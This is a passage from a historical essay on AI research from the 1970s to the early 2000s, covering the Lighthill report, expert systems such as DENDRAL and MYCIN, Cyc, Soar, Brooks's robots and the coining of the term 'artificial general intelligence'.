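Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory was the obvious target. By 1973 its robot, Freddy II, could pick the parts of a toy out of a heap and assemble them, which was the sort of work Lighthill doubted. According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, the laboratory's founders had also quarrelled about the aims of AI from the outset, and the council commissioned the report because it had heard about the quarrel.

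Lighthill's report was also less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him at the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), saying that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing Michie's funding.

After a review in 1974, the university put most of its AI research into one department and moved Michie into a separate unit. The department had only four academic staff by 1979, according to Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*. It continued to produce useful work, including a version of the logic programming language Prolog that spread widely.

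Accounts differ on how far the damage extended. In *Brain boxes* (2025), Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, blames the report for drastic cuts worldwide. Haigh doubts this. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during what many accounts call the first "AI winter".

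Both sides could be partly right, because membership measures interest in AI rather than funding. A few famous laboratories could have lost money while more people taught and studied AI, and Haigh allows for this. But there is little evidence that a British report caused the American cuts, and Congress had given American funders a separate reason to make them.

### American defence money

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for most of the AI research at MIT and Stanford. It chose groups it trusted and did not ask them for particular results. This suited people working on general intelligence, who could not predict what they would finish within three years.

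The arrangement ended because of the Vietnam War. Members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1969 the Mansfield Amendment barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA itself to 1973. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, wanted a clearer military justification for each grant and attached more conditions.

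Peter Hart, for example, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where the robot Shakey was built. When ARPA's money for Shakey ran out, he turned to PROSPECTOR, a program that gave advice on geology. He later ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and co-founded a firm that sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists in one domain.

### The case for knowledge: DENDRAL and MYCIN

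Hart could turn to specialised programs because Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had already shown that they could work. Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL at Stanford in 1965 to identify chemical compounds. A chemist gave it a compound's formula and the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and records their masses. DENDRAL then had to work out how the atoms fitted together.

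To identify a molecule, DENDRAL had to search a large number of possible structures. Even a simple formula, such as 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogens, has 366,319. DENDRAL could generate candidates systematically, but it also used chemists' rules about which bonds tend to break and which fragments result to rule out most structures before building them. It then predicted what the spectrometer would show for each remaining structure and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the actual reading.

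Feigenbaum concluded from DENDRAL that a program's power comes mainly from its knowledge rather than its reasoning methods. Knowledge of chemistry had narrowed the program's search far more than any general heuristic could. Lighthill, who criticised much of AI research, called DENDRAL an excellent example of successful work and gave the same explanation for its success.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, applied the idea to medicine. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules taken from specialists. One of them, slightly reworded, was:

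> If the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.7 is a certainty factor. It runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and records how strongly a specialist thought the conditions supported the conclusion. If a second rule supported *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.4, MYCIN closed 40 percent of the remaining gap to certainty, giving 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. MYCIN worked backwards, much as the Logic Theorist had. To find out whether the organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, prompting the doctor for information when no rule could help.

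In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they collected a recommended treatment from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from elsewhere then rated every recommendation without knowing its source, so each source received 80 ratings.

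| Source of the treatment | Ratings of "acceptable" or better |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

The test showed that a program could match specialists on a problem where they often disagreed with one another, though MYCIN's lead over the best specialist, two ratings out of 80, was too small to show that it was better. No general problem solver had done anything comparable.

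Doctors never used MYCIN routinely, and it had no competence outside its rules. In his 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy wrote that if a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration first, and MYCIN had no information about dehydration.

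Feigenbaum's group did try to reuse the reasoning part by removing the medical rules and keeping the rest as EMYCIN, a "shell" that others could fill with rules from another field. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a "knowledge engineer" did this by interviewing experts, writing rules, running them on test cases, tracing each mistake back to a rule and then returning to the expert. Like the General Problem Solver, EMYCIN depended on people to prepare it for each new domain.

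### The Fifth Generation project

Japan made the most ambitious attempt to build on this work. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, designed to draw conclusions from facts and rules instead of mainly doing arithmetic. The planners wanted machines with many processors working in parallel that could perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second. They hoped these machines would converse in ordinary language, translate, understand speech and pictures, and give expert advice.

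The government spent more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. By 1992 the researchers had built prototypes with up to 512 processors that performed more than 100 million inferences a second, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. They also wrote experimental programs for proving theorems and legal reasoning. But they had not built a machine that could hold a conversation. Companies saw little reason to buy the hardware, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

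Many in the field took the project's failure as confirmation that grand projects aimed at intelligence as a whole were a mistake. Pennachin and Goertzel disagreed. They thought the project failed because it was pure engineering with no theory of mind behind it, and that researchers should have learned to start from a better theory.

Neither lesson is very well supported. The project mostly tested whether fast logical deduction would make the other abilities easier to build, and apparently it did not. That is evidence against one route to general intelligence, but a project based on a better theory of mind might have failed too. Pennachin and Goertzel were also promoting their own theory of mind.

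### The boom and the AI winter

Japan's Fifth Generation project had more effect abroad than its results would suggest, because it frightened other governments into spending. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with self-driving military vehicles as a test case. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which helped Edinburgh's AI department grow from 4 academic staff to 15.

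Companies were also spending on expert systems. The computer manufacturer DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations of its machines. The first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Hart recalled that a new expert systems company seemed to appear every week.

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed to drive, the Japanese gave up, the start-ups collapsed and nobody could get funding for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". Much of it happened within a few years. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for computers built to run the AI language Lisp collapsed around the same time.

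Expert systems proved expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff working on its rules and the software around them, and few other companies could afford that. So the failure of the 1980s was largely a failure of specialised AI, but it did not send researchers back to the general problem. Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research* that such busts affect research funding as well as commercial investment, and general research was even harder to sell than expert systems.

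Haigh considers this the only real AI winter and describes it as a two-decade slump. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in a large collection of English books had fallen to less than a third of their peak. But Haigh cautions that the slump may not have extended much beyond America and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. References in books are also an imperfect measure of research, because many researchers continued similar work but stopped calling it AI.

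### Shared tests and statistics

Speech recognition recovered under a different system of evaluation. In 1969 Pierce, who had chaired the translation committee, attacked speech research for rewarding impressive demonstrations that taught nobody anything. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne gave every team the same recordings and had a government standards laboratory score the results.

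The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "show me all the ships in the Pacific" and the system prints "show me small ships in the Pacific", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of eight, an error rate of 25 percent.

This made it hard to pass off a lucky demonstration as progress, and funders could watch the number fall from year to year. Researchers in other areas adopted the same approach, using shared collections of handwritten digits, parsed sentences and documents to search. It also addressed one of McCarthy's complaints about AI, the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked or what they had learned from it.

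Ranking programs by their error rates on individual tasks left part of McCarthy's complaint unanswered. He had objected that a newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if nobody could look inside the programs to see why they lost, and a table of error rates doesn't explain why a program failed either. The rankings also put general systems at a disadvantage, because a program that had learned ten tasks by itself but was mediocre at all of them would come near the bottom of every table.

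Statistical methods did well on these tests. Around 1990 a group at IBM returned to translation, using more than a million pairs of matching sentences from the French and English records of the Canadian parliament. Given a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is how probable the sentence is as English, and P(*f* | *e*) is how probable the French is as a translation of it. The program estimated both from text, so nobody had to write rules.

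The same method may also get round the onion problem. A program that has processed enough English will give a higher probability to "wheat, peas, onions" than to "wheat, peas, bows", even though nobody has told it what a seed is. Relying on probability was a large change for AI. In a later Communications of the ACM column, Haigh writes that the methods that dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability". Haigh adds that neural networks did not start the shift.

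Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook, describe the change as AI adopting the scientific method. Researchers began to build on existing theories, support their claims with theorems or experiments, and work on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, quote this passage as a description of how the field lost sight of its original aim. Both accounts seem right. The standards of evidence did improve, but a project on general intelligence could hardly meet them because there was no agreed test for it.

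### Ambition and reputation

Failed forecasts also embarrassed people who had not made them. Lighthill reported that most AI researchers were disappointed with the field's progress and that the "inflated predictions" of a few had made things worse. In 1972, some of his correspondents were still predicting that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. McCarthy thought that somebody would eventually find an adequate general scheme for intelligence, but he wrote that it would be "a great relief" if the inventors of new schemes were more guarded about them.

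In McDermott's worst case, everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". This also happened. Researchers on neural networks worked under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, partly because the mainstream of AI had excluded them. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers". Wang writes that human-level AI became "less taboo" as a topic only between about 2004 and 2007.

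The evidence that young researchers gave up on general intelligence because they feared for their jobs is weaker than the evidence for the other causes. It consists mostly of recollections, some from people who felt excluded, and it does not show how many researchers made this choice. Some may have found speech or vision more interesting. A few well-known projects, including Cyc, Soar and Rodney Brooks's robots, kept wider aims throughout the period and received funding for them.

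### Deep Blue

Chess shows how far the field had moved from its founders' reasons for studying particular problems. McCarthy quoted a Soviet colleague who called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient to study. Chess was meant to teach researchers about thinking in general. McCarthy expected that a program would need new abilities to reach master level, such as recognising the patterns behind "chess ideas" and breaking a position into parts to analyse separately. He had bet £250 that a program would be able to beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978, and he lost.

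Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in New York in May 1997, mainly by doing more of what earlier programs had done. It ran on a 30-processor supercomputer with 480 chips designed solely for chess. Its builders had given it some 8,000 features for judging a position, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. Lighthill had also anticipated part of this in 1972, when he noted that computer manufacturers had a commercial reason to pay for a spectacular victory over a strong human player.

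Deep Blue fulfilled the founders' chess forecast, but it could not have played draughts without a new program and probably new chips. IBM retired it after the match. Reviewing a book on computer chess for *Science* in 1997, McCarthy imagined that geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He wrote that this would have produced some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

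## Projects that kept the general aim in the 1980s and 1990s: Cyc, Soar and Brooks's robots

While most AI researchers in the 1980s and 1990s worked on specialised programs, a few kept trying to build general machines. They disagreed about what the specialised programs lacked. Doug Lenat thought they lacked common sense, and set out to write it all down in Cyc. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom thought the missing piece was a single architecture that could handle every task, and designed Soar to be one. Rodney Brooks thought an intelligent machine needed a body, and that other researchers were wrong to start with abstract reasoning instead of perception and movement.

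### Cyc: writing down common sense

Lenat had built programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. AM, his doctoral project of 1976, started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered the prime numbers, but its later output was mostly trivial. Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so people would have to supply a great deal of knowledge first.

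In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) applied the same diagnosis to expert systems, which were brittle, meaning that they broke down on cases their builders had not foreseen. A doctor faced with such a case can fall back on more general knowledge or borrow an idea from a remote field, such as containing an infection the way a general contains an invasion, but the medical expert system MYCIN could do neither.

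Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *CYC*, puts the initial budget at $50 million and calls the project the most severe test yet of Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis. Lenat planned for his staff to spend ten years encoding 400 encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them.

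The second part, which encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it, was the important one. A progress report, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), gives examples: people have to be awake to eat; nobody can remember events that have not happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

To find these unstated facts, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer had assumed the reader already knew something. If a horse enters a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were changed to "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. The staff therefore had to enter the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then look for a more general version, such as that animals have heads.

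### An assertion and an inference

Cyc stores its assertions in CycL, a language based on formal logic. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the statement that people love their children as an example:

> (∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

Suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description does not mention a smile, but a program with a handful of such rules can work it out:

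1. A daughter is a child and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

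The program starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling and combines statements until two of them contradict each other, which shows that the person is smiling. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the answer.

Every one of these rules has exceptions. Some parents cry, for example. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and the conclusion as a strong argument, not a proof. It also files assertions under contexts, because some hold only in certain situations. People can't normally see another person's heart, but a surgeon sometimes can. Since new information can now overturn an old conclusion, Cyc largely answers Bar-Hillel's objection to McCarthy's Advice Taker. Lenat's team tried certainty factors like MYCIN's but gave them up, because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules and nobody could keep the numbers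 consistent.

### The general reasoner that Lenat switched off

By 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written assertions, which had taken 100 person-years of work. By 2023 it had tens of millions of assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years. These counts are a poor measure of quality, because one good rule can replace a huge number of bad ones. For example, to record that no moose is a mouse, the staff entered the standard biological classification and added a rule that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, this saved them from writing about 100 million statements.

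Reasoning with all this was harder, because the team wanted a language that could express nearly anything people say, including what one government believes another wants, and general proof methods are far too slow in such a language. So they wrote special-purpose reasoners. One looks up chains of locations, to confirm that Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013, which made Cyc slightly faster.

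When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they reached the answer more quickly, and often wrote another reasoner. This method seems awkward for a project whose premise was that knowledge was the main thing missing from AI. Knowledge engineers had built expert systems in much the same way.

### What became of Cyc

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc kept changing. In 1985 he expected the project to take a decade. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn by reading, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he expected volunteers on the internet to bring it to 100 million assertions by 2007, roughly the number he thought an ordinary person knows. But in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described a process in which people checked every assertion by hand.

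Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors search for patients suitable for clinical studies by typing requests in English. The system was useful, but a good specialised system might do something similar, and the developers had to add new medical knowledge to Cyc for it.

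*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) reported that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few of them used it. Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning, thought the field might be neglecting something valuable. But the Cyc team had published few examples of what the system could do and no proper evaluation, so outsiders could not judge its value.

Lenat died in 2023. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told Stanford Magazine (*He Taught AI the Facts of Life*) that its techniques for handling context and hierarchies have since touched most people's lives. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes a harsher verdict, that the project "has failed" after spending $200 million on about 30 million assertions, or nearly $7 each. This is fair as a judgement on the original aim, because Cyc never began to educate itself, though Lenat's company,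 Cycorp, was still selling it to businesses in 2025.

Lenat was right that machines need knowledge of the world to understand language. To understand "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box", for example, one has to know something about the sizes of boxes, writing pens and enclosures. He also held that statistics could not settle such cases, but large language models now do so routinely, using knowledge picked up from text rather than entered by hand. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model, so that the model could supply candidate facts and Cyc could check the model's reasoning.

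### Soar: one architecture for everything

Newell criticized psychology as much as AI. In his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he observed that psychologists kept discovering separate phenomena and asking yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of the mind.

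In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell argued for building one theory to cover all of cognition. A person who reads an instruction, remembers a phone number and dials it does so with one mind, so the theories of reading, memory and movement have to fit together. Having to use the same mechanisms for a hundred tasks also gives researchers far less freedom to pick whatever suits each task, and each new experiment tests the whole theory. Newell accepted that any early candidate would be wrong in places, and he wanted researchers to repair and extend it instead of starting again.

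The main risk is that the mind may not be unified in this way. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that it consists of many small, dissimilar processes. If so, looking for a single set of mechanisms would be a mistake, although the processes would still need a way to work together.

Newell's own candidate was Soar, which he, Laird and Rosenbloom had first built in 1982. Soar keeps if-then rules in long-term memory and a description of the current situation in working memory. In each decision cycle, it takes in new information, and the rules that match the situation propose operators, or possible next steps. Other rules may add preferences among these operators. Soar then selects an operator, applies it and begins again.

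A water jug puzzle, which *NL2GenSym* (2025) also uses to explain Soar, shows what happens when Soar's rules don't determine its next step. There is a tap, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, and the goal is to have exactly 1 litre in the small jug. The operators are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring one into the other. Both jugs start empty, and the rules propose filling either of them. If no rule ranks one above the other, Soar cannot choose, and its designers call this an impasse.

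Soar responds by creating a subgoal of choosing between the two operators and running the same decision cycle on it. With suitable rules, it can try each option on an internal copy of the puzzle. Starting with the small jug gives a solution in four moves: fill it, pour it into the large jug, fill it again, and pour until the large jug is full. The large jug has room for only 2 more litres, so 1 litre remains in the small jug. Starting with the large jug takes at least six moves. The subgoal therefore produces a preference for the small jug, and the original cycle continues.

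Soar then learns from this by a process called chunking. It traces which facts from before the impasse led to the result, and turns them into a new rule. Here the rule would be roughly that if both jugs are empty and the goal is 1 litre in the small jug, Soar should fill that jug first. The next time this situation comes up, the rule applies immediately and there is no impasse.

This was an advance on the General Problem Solver, which kept nothing from one problem to the next. Soar could set a subgoal whenever it lacked the knowledge to continue, and it kept what it worked out. But a person still had to supply the jugs, the operators and the rules for trying them out. Chunking also mainly saves repeated effort, because each new rule follows from what Soar already had. Newell nevertheless proposed that all long-term learning works by chunking, as *Memory As A Monadic Control Construct In Problem-Solving*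 explains. Soar's developers later added separate memories for facts and past events, and a way to learn from rewards, which suggests that chunking was not enough.

In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise, using more than 5,000 rules. This showed that the architecture could run complicated agents in real time, but not that it had general intelligence, because people had written those rules for air combat and would have had to write new ones for anything else.

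Researchers still use Soar, and some now use language models to supply knowledge it lacks. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking stores the answer as a permanent rule. People therefore have to write fewer rules by hand, but a wrong answer could also become permanent.

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon, also combines if-then rules with a working memory, but it follows human limits much more closely. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) explains that its rules have access to only a few small buffers, which hold things such as the current goal and the last fact retrieved. How quickly it retrieves a fact depends on the fact's activation, which rises with use and fades with time. In a simple version, each past use contributes 1/√t, where t is the number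 of seconds since that use, and retrieval time is inversely proportional to the total. A fact last used 100 seconds ago has a total of 0.1. If it was also used 4 seconds ago, the total is 0.6, so retrieval should be six times as fast. Psychologists can check such predictions against people, and ACT-R has worked well for this purpose. Its success at predicting how people do particular tasks is not evidence that it could learn new ones without a modeller's help.

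### Brooks: robots without a model of the world

Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought Shakey's designers had divided the problem badly. Shakey built a model of its surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair. In 1986 Brooks published an alternative, the subsumption architecture, which divides a robot's control system into layers that each produce a complete behaviour.

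His robot Allen had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers:

1. The bottom layer avoided collisions. It steered away from nearby objects and stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.
2. The middle layer made the robot wander, by choosing a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The top layer picked out distant places and headed for them, overriding the wandering.

A higher layer could replace some of the signals in the layers below, but those layers kept running. If the exploring layer broke, Allen would still wander without hitting anything. Brooks could also get each layer working before he added the next.

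Another of the group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. One part of the system found a can and drove up to it. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. The arm and hand responded to these physical cues, and the part that found the can never sent the arm a message that it was there.

Brooks drew a general argument from this in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He argued that AI researchers had been reducing the world to a few neat symbols and leaving their programs only the easy part of the problem. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around, but only a few million more to get from apes to people who could do algebra, which suggested to him that reasoning would be fairly simple once the rest was in place. He also argued that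 a robot that keeps looking has little need for an internal model, because it can "use the world as its own model". Such a robot avoids much of the frame problem, since it can look at a lamp to see whether it is still on instead of having to deduce it.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it sounds. The time evolution took to produce something is a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers, and computers were doing algebra long before they could cross a room. The argument against models works well for things a robot can sense, but a great deal of intelligence concerns things it cannot, such as whether a shop will be open tomorrow or what would have happened if it had turned left. The philosopher David Kirsh pressed this objection in a 1991 reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*

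Brooks's group had a partial answer in Maja Matarić's robot Toto, which learned the landmarks in a building and could find its way back to them. Each landmark was a small behaviour in the network, so there was no central map. But the network as a whole stored where things were, which seems to count as a representation.

Cog was the real test of Brooks's approach. In 1993 his group abandoned its plan to build robots modelled on successively more complex animals and began building a humanoid robot with a head, cameras and arms but no legs. They hoped it would develop human-like abilities by interacting with people and objects. By the time the project ended in 2003, Cog had learned to point at things it could see, turned cranks, played with a Slinky, and prodded objects to find out where one ended and the next began. These were respectable results in robotics, but Cog never learned to hold a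 conversation or plan a day, and its skills did not combine into anything like a child's general ability to learn.

The failure of Cog, one small laboratory's project, is weak evidence against embodiment. In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, Brooks considered several explanations for why robots were still so unlike animals: the settings might be wrong, the models too simple or the computers too slow, or researchers might be missing some principle altogether. Any of these could be true of Cog. Its failure is better evidence against the hope that reasoning would come fairly easily once a robot could see and reach.

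Brooks's approach worked much better in people's homes. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and got around furniture with simple reactive behaviours. In 2015, however, the company introduced a Roomba that built a map so that it could clean a whole floor systematically. Language models have since learned to handle a wide range of abstract problems without a body, which counts strongly against the view that intelligence has to begin with one. A defender of that view could answer that these models learned from text written by people with bodies.

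### Why neural networks produced few attempts

Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s after researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection to reduce a network's errors. In 2007, Pennachin and Goertzel found fewer "frontal assaults" on general intelligence in neural network research than in symbolic AI. They mentioned Stephen Grossberg, who modelled the functions of particular brain regions, and suggested that someone might eventually combine such models.

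Size was one obstacle. A network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes had fewer than 10,000 adjustable values and learned from about 7,000 handwritten digits, too small a system for anyone to reasonably expect it to grow into a mind. Networks also had trouble learning several things in turn. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the ability to do the first. Many people in the field also had a different purpose. They wanted to explain how brains recognise words or store memories, and a small network that did one thing was well suited to that.

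## The name "artificial general intelligence" and the community that formed around it

Lenat, Newell and Brooks all hoped to build general machines, but they had no common name for that aim. The name that eventually spread, "artificial general intelligence", came from outside the leading laboratories. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in a warning about war. About five years later, a group around Ben Goertzel arrived at it independently while looking for a book title. The group went on to found a conference, a journal and a society under that name.

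### Gubrud's warning

Gubrud wrote his paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines and materials molecule by molecule. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" by three conditions:

1. The system rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed.
2. It can acquire general knowledge, manipulate it and reason with it.
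3. People can use it in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

For Gubrud, the system had to be able to replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. His definition is therefore closer to human-level AI than to what Goertzel's group later meant by the same words. Gubrud touched on learning only in the second condition, whereas Peter Voss, one of that group, defined general intelligence as the ability to learn.

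Gubrud was interested in machines that could replace people because he thought people had always limited how fast countries could arm and fight. People get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Machines that did their jobs would remove this limit, and factories could build more of them without having to school each one for twenty years. A government could then automate its whole arms industry and order it into action immediately.

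Gubrud worried most about combining such machines with factories that build copies of themselves. If a factory could copy itself in 15 minutes, which he thought might eventually be possible, a country that started an hour before its rival would be four doublings ahead, with 16 times as many factories. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to start first, and whoever was ahead would have a reason to attack before the other caught up. Gubrud recommended intrusive inspections, a ban on weapons in orbit and, in the long run, a single international security system.

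Nobody has built factories like these. Gubrud argued that advanced AI could lead to much the same dilemmas without them, though he expected ordinary automated factories to copy themselves much more slowly. The paper seems not to have influenced how AI researchers described their work, and Goertzel heard of it only after using the phrase for several years.

### The search for a book title

In 2001, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began compiling a book provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he knew this title was too controversial. It was also awkward for him because he was then applying machine learning to genetic data and online chat, which he considered real AI too. He emailed friends for better ideas, and according to the post, Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

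Goertzel was less sure in a later interview, reproduced in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. He said either Legg or Voss had suggested the term during an email discussion, and that both might think they had invented it. Pei Wang had preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order, but the others thought the acronym GAI would not work in America. The host of the podcast InTechnology introduced Voss as one of three people who coined the term, while 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* credits Legg alone.

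The best evidence is an essay from the time, which Voss published on 22 August 2002 with "AGI" in its title. He described it as a chapter from a forthcoming book called *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. The new phrase was therefore in the book's subtitle before it became the title, and somebody must have proposed it by that August. Voss gives no hint of who did, and a phrase that emerged from a group email discussion may not have had a single inventor.

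Goertzel got some dates wrong, which is another reason not to rely heavily on either of his accounts. Both date the book to 2005, but Springer, its publisher, gives 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and 2007 as the copyright year, which is why other sources give either year. He also wrote that he first met Gubrud at the second AGI conference "in 2010". The second conference was in Washington in March 2009, and the 2010 conference, in Switzerland, was the third. 2009 seems more likely because Gubrud lived near Washington.

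According to the publisher's description of the book, this kind of work had never had a name before. Gubrud had already used the phrase in a paper, but for a future technology, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin used it for a line of research that people were pursuing at the time.

### Strong AI and human-level AI

"Strong AI" was the more confusing of two other terms already available, because it had two meanings. Searle used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, and contrasted it with "weak AI", the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Ray Kurzweil later used "strong AI" for machines with the full range of human abilities and contrasted it with "narrow AI".

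Goertzel thought that calling existing systems "weak" needlessly insulted their builders, and pointed out that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil's usage avoided the insult, but "strong" and "narrow" are not opposites. Goertzel also wanted to avoid Searle's debate, though he described it slightly wrongly. He took strong AI to be Searle's hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it has one, but Searle devised the Chinese room to refute strong AI.

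"Human-level AI" had more support among established researchers. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, proposed in 2005 that a system at this level should be able to do the jobs people do for pay. McCarthy also preferred the term. He expected reaching human level to require new ideas, and wrote that this might take five years or five hundred.

The same machine can fit one of these terms but not another. The table applies the terms to Deep Blue and to two imaginary machines that are not conscious. The first imaginary machine can learn any job as well as a person can, and the second can learn many kinds of things, but only as well as a dog can.

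| Term | Deep Blue | Learns any job | Learns like a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI (Searle) | No | No | No |
| Strong AI (Kurzweil) | No | Yes | No |
| Human-level AI (Nilsson, McCarthy) | Only at chess | Yes | No |
| AGI (Voss) | No | Yes | Yes |

Searle's term "strong AI" is of little use to an engineer. A machine could do every job in the economy without being strong AI in his sense, and no test of its work would show whether it was. His term "weak AI" does not fit Deep Blue, because its builders wanted to win at chess and were not studying the mind.

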